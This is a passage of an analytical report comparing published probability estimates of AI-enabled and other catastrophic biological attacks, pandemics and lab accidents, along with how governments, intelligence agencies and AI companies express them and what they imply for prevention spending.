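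LLMs have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. In a Metaculus contest that summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points, which supports the institute's decision to use only the strongest models.

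However, a seasonal contest can use only questions that resolve within months, and its scores barely distinguish a forecast of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. Nobody knows whether the best human forecasters are good at forecasting catastrophes, so matching them in a contest provides limited reassurance here. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risk by 2100.

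The four models' forecasts may not be independent of each other either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 LLMs for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The corresponding range among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question was 0% to 70%. Nearly a fifth of the LLMs' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what humans have written. The ensemble's models can also look up published estimates, but their forecast for 2050 is three times the expert panel's, so they are not simply copying the panel.

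Kauk also asked the LLMs for the most likely main cause. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and almost never chose malicious use, the category that included AI-enabled bioterrorism. This suggests that deliberate human misuse contributes little to their 10%, but each LLM had to choose a single cause. An AI that escaped human control and then released a pathogen would count as loss of control, so the answers don't show how much of the 10% involves pandemics.

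### The Delphi study

The June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in three rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The experts who rated the risk from "weapons and cyberattacks" gave an average 21% chance that it would lead to catastrophe by late 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.1% to 27.5%. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of individual opinions.

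The category covers people who use AI for malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the experts gave one probability for all of them. Their estimate for the biological part of this category could therefore be anywhere from nearly zero to 21%.

A second category, "dangerous capabilities", received 21.5%. It covers harm from misuse, misaligned AI or accidents. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon could belong in both categories. Adding the two figures would count such an attack twice. Axios applied its one-in-five figure both to mass harm and to AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities", which conflates having a capability with causing a catastrophe.

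In a scenario where governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the experts' estimated probability fell to 12% for both categories. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the experts on particular numbers, and accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. For weapons and cyberattacks, one may have had DNA screening in mind, another better network security and a third limits on autonomous weapons, so we can't infer from the nine-point fall in that category how much any of these would reduce the risk of a pandemic.

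## Likelihood judgments by governments, international bodies and AI companies

Governments rarely publish a single percentage for the chance of a biological attack. They use standard phrases, broad numerical bands, or words like "could" that have no agreed numerical meaning. AI companies instead announce whether a model might have crossed a danger threshold. Readers can easily mistake these statements for probabilities of an attack.

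### Phrases with numbers behind them

British intelligence analysts choose from seven phrases to express likelihood, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a range of probabilities for each. American analysts have a similar scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| UK phrase | Range | US phrase | Range |
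|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

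The phrases don't always mean what an ordinary reader would expect. British analysts use "realistic possibility" for something almost as likely as not, although the phrase suggests a slim chance.

Both scales work badly for very small probabilities. On the British scale, 0.01% and 4% are both a "remote chance", although the second is 400 times the first, and the American scale starts at 1%. The 2025 survey's two figures, 0.3% and 1.5%, would both be a "remote chance", so a minister who saw only the phrases would not notice the fivefold increase.

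Analysts report their confidence separately from the likelihood. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 50% estimate that a secretive government has a weapons programme. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Low confidence means that one new report could change the estimate a lot, not that the event is less likely. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might take "high confidence" to mean "high probability".

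### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government publishes numerical likelihood bands for the risks in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. Officials score the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, with bands of less than 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and more than 25%. They also score its impact from 1 to 5 and plot the two scores on a matrix. Three of the likelihood scores fall within the intelligence phrase "remote chance", so the register separates small risks more finely.

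Each score applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. This is sensible for planning how many hospital beds to provide, but those extremes can account for most of the expected deaths from pandemics, so the register is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The impact scale also has a ceiling. In a related assessment by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), an epidemic that killed 5 million people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 5,001.

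The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at 5–25%, or roughly 1–6% a year. In its scenario, up to half the population falls ill. The guide calls this likelihood "High", but the key in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) labels the same band "highly unlikely". The 2026 register still uses that label, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Both labels are defensible, since 5–25% is high for a national disaster but low in everyday terms. Readers could still get opposite impressions depending on which one a newspaper quotes.

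Two parts of the government also seem to disagree about the likelihood of a pandemic. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reports that UKHSA put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25%. The influenza scenario in UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is adapted from the register's, with half the population ill. The two estimates could be very close, since 24% and 26% fall in different bands. For comparison, four influenza pandemics in the last 100 years imply an 18% chance of at least one in five years, though many such pandemics would be milder than the scenario.

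The register also scores "disease X", a hypothetical pandemic from an unknown pathogen, whereas UKHSA considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. None of the agency's 22 risks is a deliberate release.

The register groups deliberate biological attacks with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN). The Record reported that an earlier edition gave a larger-scale CBRN attack a 1–5% chance. The government assesses malicious risks over two years, so this is about 0.5–2.5% a year for Britain alone. That is higher than the 2025 survey's worldwide 0.3%, but it also covers non-biological attacks and attacks that kill far fewer than 100,000 people. Readers cannot work out the biological share from the published figure.

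The matrix shows attacks scored over two years beside pandemics scored over five, but a 1–5% risk over two years is about 2.5–12% over five. According to the Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, the position of these attacks on the matrix is also an average of several scenarios. If officials scored one scenario's likelihood as 1 and another's as 5, the average would be 3, or 1–5%, even though the chance of at least one of them happening would be above 25%.

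The register gives no figure for AI's contribution. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. AI would presumably raise the attackers' capability. The departments responsible for each risk have to consider how AI might make it worse, but the only example in the UK government's guide is cyberattacks.

In the foreword to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report, the minister responsible calls biological risks "an existential threat to our way of life", which is stronger language than the matrix contains. The minister's example is COVID-19, so the phrase has little to do with existential catastrophe as philosophers define it.

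### The US Annual Threat Assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gives no probability of a biological attack in its latest Annual Threat Assessment, published in March, which looks mainly one year ahead. It does judge that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" know how to produce and use traditional biological agents. On ODNI's scale, "probably" means 55–80%. It isn't clear whether the word applies to each country separately or to all three together. If it applies to each separately and the probabilities are independent, the chance that all three have this ability is only 17–51%.

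The analysts also write that Russia "probably" will keep respecting the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons unless its war in Ukraine changes significantly. By the official definition of "probably", this leaves a 20–45% chance that Russia breaks the norm without any such change. I doubt the analysts meant to give so high a chance. They may have used "probably" as an ordinary hedge, and Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use some phrases differently from the official definitions.

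The analysts are vaguer about new technology. They write that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" or make accidental releases more likely. "Could" is not on the American scale, and the British guidance warns against similar uses of "might", which imply a judgment without making it clear.

The assessment mentions that AI could help design weapons in general but doesn't connect it with biological weapons. The agencies were describing the most direct threats of the coming year, and most of the state programmes they cover aim at uses such as targeted killings, which need not involve a contagious disease. The omission of AI-enabled biological weapons therefore isn't evidence that the agencies consider the risk negligible.

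### Scientific assessments of AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, deals mostly with current general-purpose models. The panel reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The panel gives no probability and finds it hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hinder people from making such weapons. It relies partly on the companies' decisions, so its report does not independently confirm that those decisions were right.

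A committee of the US National Academies focused on specialised tools for biological design in its 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Its finding on capability was that the tools of the time could design simple molecules but not an entirely new virus. This soon became outdated. In September 2025 researchers reported working viruses, which infect only bacteria, with genomes written by an AI model. The researchers had used a known virus as a guide, so their result did not fully contradict the committee's finding, but that finding was reassuring only about the tools the committee had examined.

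In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task as those with only the internet. This is good evidence that AI helps non-experts plan such tasks on paper, but it doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed.

Industry bodies tend to discuss possibilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents combined with biological design tools "may" lower the barriers for novices and let experts develop worse threats. Some of this concerns future systems, such as agents that could coordinate several advanced tools through a whole project. The forum doesn't estimate how likely any of it is.

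In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) apply the official British scale of likelihood phrases to catastrophic terrorism. They judge that AI-assisted planning is "likely or probable" to increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, and that an increase in severity is a "realistic possibility". They warn that these phrases express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size. A 70% chance that the success rate will rise is compatible with a rise of one hundredth or a tenfold rise.

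### What AI companies mean by "cannot rule out"

The three leading American developers define their biological thresholds differently. OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if the model can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. Anthropic sets its threshold at significant help for people with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's threshold requires that a model's help to actors with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

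The same model can meet one of these definitions but not another. Because OpenAI compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline, a new model could be "High" even if it adds nothing to what other chatbots already offer. Google DeepMind's definition depends partly on how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die. Anterola and colleagues show that, for cyberattacks, a model can reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. The same could happen in biology if very few people wanted to start an epidemic.

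In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High", though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below the threshold. Anthropic was still taking the same precaution with its latest models in September 2026.

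"Cannot rule out" is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. Let *q* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards, and *L* the expected harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth adding when

*q* × *L* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*L*.

If the harm is 50 times the cost of safeguards, a company should add them once *q*, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, passes 2%. A company that is 97% sure its model is below the threshold could therefore make the same announcement as one that is 90% sure its model has crossed it.

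The probability of an attack also differs from *q*. Righetti's central estimates of the annual risk of a lone-actor epidemic are 0.15% without major help from AI and 1.05% with it. If we use his scenario as a stand-in for a company's threshold, a *q* of 3% gives an annual risk of about 0.18% and a *q* of 90% gives 0.96%. We therefore can't tell from the announcement which of these very different risks we face.

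A company can also move from "ruled out" to "cannot rule out" because its tests have become too easy, even if the danger has hardly changed. The rule is still reasonable because it makes the developer responsible for showing that a model is safe. But if three companies all fail to rule out a danger, that does not amount to three separate pieces of evidence that the danger is real.

A lack of warnings from other companies is not very reassuring either. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review that found capability thresholds in only nine of 12 published safety policies. The word "catastrophic" can also mislead, since California's law on advanced AI applies it to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The 2025 survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times the law's casualty threshold.

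### Why officials prefer words

The UK government says percentages could make intelligence judgments look too precise, because most are not based on quantitative data. This is a good reason to avoid figures as exact as 3.7%, but a weak one for avoiding numbers altogether, since a range such as 1–5% is plainly imprecise. The government publishes such ranges in its own risk register.

Secrecy also limits what governments publish. A working draft of the US *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) took estimates of likelihood and casualties for five kinds of CBRN event from a Department of Homeland Security assessment. But in an unofficial online archive, *Consolidated unclassified documentation by chapter (in progress)*, the entry for the public description of these risks reads "no numbers". Detailed figures for each type of attack might show an attacker which defences the government thought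 were weak, though a single total would reveal much less.

People who use vague words are also harder to prove wrong. Critics could hold the Graham–Talent commission to its "more likely than not" forecast once the deadline had passed, but nobody can show that it was wrong to say a threat "could" emerge. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. The US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main publications in 1976, but American analysts still mostly use words.

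The greatest drawback of likelihood judgments without numbers may be that they hide disagreements. Readers can see that UKHSA and the National Risk Register differ about pandemics because both use numerical bands. If two agencies each wrote that AI "could" help someone start an epidemic, one might mean a 0.01% chance per year and the other 1%, and neither would have reason to ask about the difference.

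## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Some published estimates look contradictory only because they describe different events. The 2025 survey's experts gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people, which comes to about 20% over 75 years if the rate stays constant. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, a threshold 8,000 times as high. The two estimates agree if 4% of the epidemics that pass the lower threshold also pass the higher one.

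To see whether 4% is plausible, suppose that death tolls follow a power law. Among epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, the share that kill at least *x* is then

(*x*/100,000)^−*α*.

For 800 million deaths this is 8,000^−*α*, which equals 4% when *α* is about 0.36. The result changes quickly with the exponent.

| Exponent *α* | Share that kill a tenth of humanity | Chance over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
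| 0.2 | 17% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 1.4 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |

Researchers have used exponents across much of this range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses 0.5 for terrorism, and Clauset and Woodard's curve for attacks with all weapons uses 1.4. The tournament's biorisk experts put the probability of a global catastrophe at 3%, which fits an exponent of about 0.21, while the superforecasters put it at 0.8%. The two groups could therefore agree on how often epidemics start and still differ almost fourfold on the probability of a global catastrophe.

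An exponent of 0.36 makes the two figures compatible, but the match is partly luck. The same exponent gives a 1.8% chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity, but the superforecasters estimated 4%. The survey also counts accidents, unmodified pathogens and epidemics that qualify only through economic damage, whereas the tournament's question covers only engineered pathogens.

### Which disagreements matter most

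The estimates still differ after we account for their definitions. Righetti's model of lone attackers gives a rough idea of how much. The table shows how his baseline of about 0.16% a year changes when only one input is moved from the bottom of his 90% range to the top for all three groups of attackers.

| Input | Annual risk, bottom of range | Annual risk, top of range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
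| Attempts per person | 0.02% | 1.8% | 100 |
| Success in the laboratory | 0.03% | 0.45% | 13 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 0.08% | 0.32% | 4 |

These are one researcher's ranges, and the last is probably too narrow. The table omits the death toll because it doesn't affect how often epidemics start. But the death toll may matter more than any other factor for the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because raising the exponent from 0.36 to 1 cuts that risk about 300-fold.

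**How many people would try.** The best argument for a low number is that tens of thousands of people can probably engineer a virus already, and none is known to have started an epidemic on purpose. Terrorists who want mass casualties usually choose simpler weapons. A Cato Institute chapter arguing that fears of nuclear terrorism are overwrought cites a recovered al-Qaeda computer that showed only $2,000–4,000 set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, Aum Shinrikyo apparently spent $30 million on sarin.

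The best argument for a high estimate is that difficulty discourages attempts. Someone who wants to start an epidemic but has no idea how will never buy equipment or appear in a database, but might do both if an AI system made the plan look feasible. The five cases of misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show that some people are interested. However, according to Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), one case may have involved a state or military research group, so the cases are weak evidence about lone attackers.

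An official count, without details, of the plots that police and intelligence agencies have stopped would help more than another laboratory study. Righetti's central rates imply more than two attempts a year worldwide. If reviewers with security clearances found only one in the past decade, those rates would look much too high. If they found dozens, the public record would be a poor guide to the number of attempts.

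The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill limits novices. Sceptics can cite Active Site's trial, in which LLMs did not help more novices finish the core laboratory tasks. The other side can reply that newer models might correct the bad plans behind many of the failures, and that an attacker could keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

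Forecasters think the risk of an outbreak rises with novices' skill, but less than proportionally. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that novices' success rate was 50% instead of 5%, their median estimate of the risk rose about fourfold, from 0.3% to 1.3%. After learning the trial's results, they lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to produce a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

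A longer trial with current models would be the most useful evidence. It would still leave part of the question open, because Portside lists access to equipment and time for repeated attempts as separate barriers, and Active Site's participants had free equipment.

The estimates differ partly because they depend on whether anyone can identify a pathogen that would cause an epidemic. *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015), written by two critics of risky influenza research, says that nobody has a validated method for predicting pandemic risk. It notes that the virus behind the 2009 influenza pandemic lacked a genetic marker that health officials treat as a warning sign. It also gives a hypothetical in which only a quarter of the strains that look dangerous in animal experiments are dangerous in people. Officials who relied on those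 experiments would then target the wrong strain three times out of four, and an attacker with the same evidence would do no better.

People who expect a higher risk can answer that one chance in four would be alarmingly high for a weapon that could kill millions, and that the strongest evidence is unpublished. The decisive experiment would be unethical, so the most we can hope for is a report from independent reviewers who have seen that evidence.

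The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how heavy the tail is, meaning how likely enormous epidemics are. Those who expect few mostly cite isolated communities and vaccines, while others mostly cite the chance that engineers could avoid the limits on natural diseases. The historical record can't settle this, but evidence about the response to new diseases is easier to get. If countries repeatedly made and distributed a vaccine against a new disease within a few months, that would strengthen the case that enormous epidemics are less likely.

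Estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI and defences will improve. Optimists expect AI-assisted vaccine development and better screening of DNA orders to keep pace with the threat. Pessimists note that harmful advice can spread in a day, while a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured.

Some of this disagreement may be about timing. In a later project on AI by Karger's institute, the worried and sceptical groups' estimates of the risk by 2100 differed 250-fold. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant work by then. Their estimates of the chance of an AI disaster within 1,000 years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptical group. If biology is similar, someone who gives a low forecast for 2028 may expect the danger to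 arrive later.

### The mean and the median

The way researchers combine answers can change the result as much as a real disagreement can. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. They didn't publish the mean, but if the most worried quarter of respondents gave 5% on average, the mean would be at least 1.25%, over four times the median.

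An invented panel of five people with the same median and quartiles gives annual probabilities of 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The mean is 1.3%. The geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is only 0.09%, because the low answers differ from the median by much larger factors than the high ones do. A reader using the mean could say that the panel expects an outbreak about every 80 years, while a reader using the geometric mean could say about every 1,100 years.

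The choice between mean and median matters less over long periods, because the highest probability can't exceed 100%. Over 75 years at constant rates, the median of the five people's probabilities is 20% and the mean is 34%.

The low answers deserve as much scrutiny as the high ones. A risk of 0.005% a year means one human-caused epidemic every 20,000 years on average, including accidents. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the past 80 years would be 0.4%. Anyone who gives this answer should be nearly certain that people caused neither the 1977 influenza pandemic nor COVID-19, or believe that the risk has fallen a lot. Some respondents may have considered only deliberate attacks.

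### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Two analysts can also get very different answers from the same kind of model. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) assumes that two terrorist groups could plausibly pursue a nuclear bomb and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. It gives each attempt a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or the material for one, a 40% chance of then producing a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6% chance of success, and the risk of a nuclear attack by either group is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

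The political scientist John Mueller counted twenty obstacles. If a group has an even chance of overcoming each one, about one attempt in a million succeeds. If the chance is one in three, one attempt in 3.5 billion succeeds.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, find a gap of nine orders of magnitude between Mueller's lowest figure and the political scientist Graham Allison's forecast that an attack was "more likely than not". They describe both as annual probabilities, but Allison was forecasting a decade and Mueller's odds are for one attempt. If both are converted to probabilities per decade, using Bunn's figure of six attempts a decade, they still differ by a factor of about 300 million.

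Modest disagreements about the chance of overcoming each obstacle may help explain the gap. If a group faces twenty obstacles and has about an 87% chance of overcoming each, its overall chance of success is Bunn's 5.6%. If the chance for each is 50%, the overall chance is almost 60,000 times lower.

Mueller treats the obstacles as independent, which probably makes his result too low. Bunn's broad steps avoid this problem but can make it harder to see how difficult each one is. Bunn gave terrorists a 40% chance of building a bomb once they had the material, whereas two Swiss physicists quoted in the Cato Institute chapter thought the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group".

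Bunn also had to allow for undetected attempts. The three to six known cases in 15 years implied a rate of 10–20% a year for each of two groups, so he used 30%.

Readers can check Bunn's work because he published his inputs. In one example, a counterterrorism policy removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. He reports that the ten-year risk falls to 9.4%, but he seems to have applied the 40% cut twice. Applying it once gives 15%.

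Twenty years have passed without a nuclear attack by terrorists. Bunn's estimate of 3.4% a year implied a 50% chance of this, so the outcome was only about twice as likely under Mueller's tiny estimates as under Bunn's. Allison's deadline has passed too, and in a 2018 article for NDU Press he accepted that it was fair to ask whether his assessment had been wrong.

Downes and Hobbs conclude that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", with too little relevant data for any probability to mean much, and that models are better used to find out where analysts disagree. Their advice about models is good, but their pessimism about numbers applies only partly to biology. Researchers can measure laboratory skill in trials and have records of accidents and natural epidemics, though they have much less evidence about how many people would attempt an attack. Policymakers still need a number even if analysts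 refuse to give one. Karger argues that policymakers who debate these risks already assume the risks are large enough to matter, usually without saying how large.

### Fouchier and his critics on laboratory accidents

Those who disagree about the risk of laboratory accidents started from the same data. US laboratories reported four infections in high-containment (BSL-3) facilities between 2004 and 2010, over 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby combined this rate, about 0.2% per laboratory-year, with a 5–60% chance that an infected worker would cause wider spread. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports that they arrived at a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

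The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did research of this kind, estimated that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. His calculation, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, starts from the fact that none of the reported infections involved a virus, which he takes to mean a rate below 1 per 70,000 worker-years. With ten workers and a 60% chance of spread, that would be one event in about 12,000 years. He then applies six adjustments that together reduce the risk by a factor of almost 3 million.

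| Reason for the adjustment | Fouchier divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Better containment and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated workers | about 3 | The accident record already includes vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
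| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | This may not hold in other experiments |

Fouchier concedes that nobody has measured the benefit of the extra containment and calls his tenfold reduction conservative. Without that factor and the two factors of 100, his estimate would be one event in 330,000 years.

The more serious problem is that the safeguards can all fail together. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed the material was safe. Quarantine and drugs at the laboratory that sent the material don't protect workers at the laboratory that received it. Fouchier's last three adjustments reduce the chance of onward spread 20,000-fold. If one infection in 100 bypassed them, the reduction would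 be less than 100-fold, and his final risk estimate would be about 200 times as high.

The estimates also differ because they use different accident data. Fouchier's critics prefer figures from US government laboratories that recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, an infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker each year. This is more than 600 times Fouchier's starting rate, though it isn't limited to viral infections.

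Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory should be safer than average, and his critics agreed that an assessment should give some credit for this. But his estimate covers only one laboratory. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories doing similar work by 2017, and notes that low annual risks add up over many facilities and years.

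Gryphon Scientific later estimated 0.002–0.1% a year for all such research in the United States, which is far closer to the critics' figure than to Fouchier's. Two of the firm's staff then called for basic research on biosafety (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*). Data on how often trained workers make mistakes, and how often they notice them, could replace several of the guesses in the table.

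### Selection, incentives and starting beliefs

Biosecurity experts may be more worried than other scientists because worried people choose the field, or because of what they learned there. Either would produce the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by paying randomly chosen biologists to study biosecurity for several months and comparing their estimates before and after.

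Superforecasters are a selected group too, because short-range questions often reward people who assume that nothing dramatic will happen.

Financial and professional interests can also push estimates up or down. Fouchier disclosed that he had public funding for the research he was defending and a patent on a related technique, while his critics had already called for a moratorium. AI companies may want low estimates so that they can release their models, but Portside raises the possibility that warnings about AI are a way to advertise its power before a company sells shares. Since the same company can have reasons to exaggerate the risk and to play it down, knowing that it has an interest doesn't tell us which way to adjust its estimate.

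Forecasters can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree because they started from different beliefs. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon let novices make a dangerous virus, and another thinks there is a 1% chance. A new trial then gives a result that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first forecaster should raise their estimate to about 83%, and the second to about 5%.

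Such strong evidence may be rare. In the project on AI risk that Karger described, the two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer. They expected the best question to narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

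## What the estimates imply for spending on prevention

A government can decide how much to spend on preventing epidemics by comparing the cost with the harm it expects to avoid. If a measure lowers the annual probability of an epidemic from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and an average epidemic does harm *H*, the measure is worth its annual cost *C* when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *C*.

The value of spending on prevention depends only on how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe. A 5% risk that nobody can reduce justifies no spending on prevention, though it may justify more hospital beds.

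To compare deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $8.75 million.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary with the method and with people's incomes. *Preparing for a “dirty bomb” attack* uses two German values, €4.5 million and €1.6 million, both from studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Glennerster and colleagues use $1.3 million for the world and cite $7.2 million for the United States from the same source. Righetti uses $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

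### A worked example

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if model safeguards and DNA-order screening were also in place, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the survey's threshold, the two measures save an expected 850 lives a year, worth about $7.4 billion at $8.75 million per life. If it kills 2.5 million, Righetti's central figure, they save an expected 21,250 lives a year, worth about $186 billion.

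The starting risk of 1.25% assumes that AI helps novices far more than any laboratory trial has found. If AI instead raised the risk only from 0.3% to 0.4%, and the measures again removed about nine-tenths of the increase, they would lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points.

| AI's effect | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths saved a year | Value at $8.75 million | Value at $1.3 million |
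|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.5 million | 21,250 | $186 billion | $28 billion |
| Large | 100,000 | 850 | $7.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Small | 2.5 million | 2,250 | $20 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Small | 100,000 | 90 | $0.8 billion | $0.12 billion |

The highest value is about 1,600 times the lowest. Differences in the death toll account for a factor of 25, AI's effect for about 9, and the value of a life for about 7. The death toll contributes more to this range than AI's effect, which is the subject of most of the public argument.

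The lower value of a life is the better choice for a worldwide estimate, because most of the victims would live outside rich countries. A US government that counted only American deaths could value each at $8.75 million, but if the disease struck every country equally, Americans would be only about 4% of the victims, which gives an average of $350,000 per death worldwide.

All these sums leave out economic damage. In Glennerster and colleagues' estimates for natural pandemics, deaths account for 73% of the losses, and lost output and schooling account for the rest. Adding economic damage in the same proportion would raise the totals by more than a third.

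### Righetti's $100 billion a year

Righetti estimates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year if it greatly helped science graduates with laboratory work and planning. He values this harm at about $100 billion, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Valuing each death at $1.3 million would give about $16 billion. He estimates that the added harm would be about $440 billion if AI or other tools also helped to discover new viruses.

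He argues that both scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". His summary gives the threshold as $100 billion, but the definition he quotes later requires either thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 12,000 deaths meet the first condition, but the $100 billion is too low to meet the second, and it measures what people would pay to avoid dying rather than economic damage.

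The comparison also mixes the size of a single event with an average over many years, in most of which nobody would die. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills at least 10,000 people and so would count as severe harm, whether its annual probability was 1% or one in a million. A company therefore can't use the definition to decide how much to spend on safeguards, but it can use the expected deaths. Righetti concludes that the risk requires "action, but not overreaction". He compares targeted safeguards to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars.

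### Screening DNA orders

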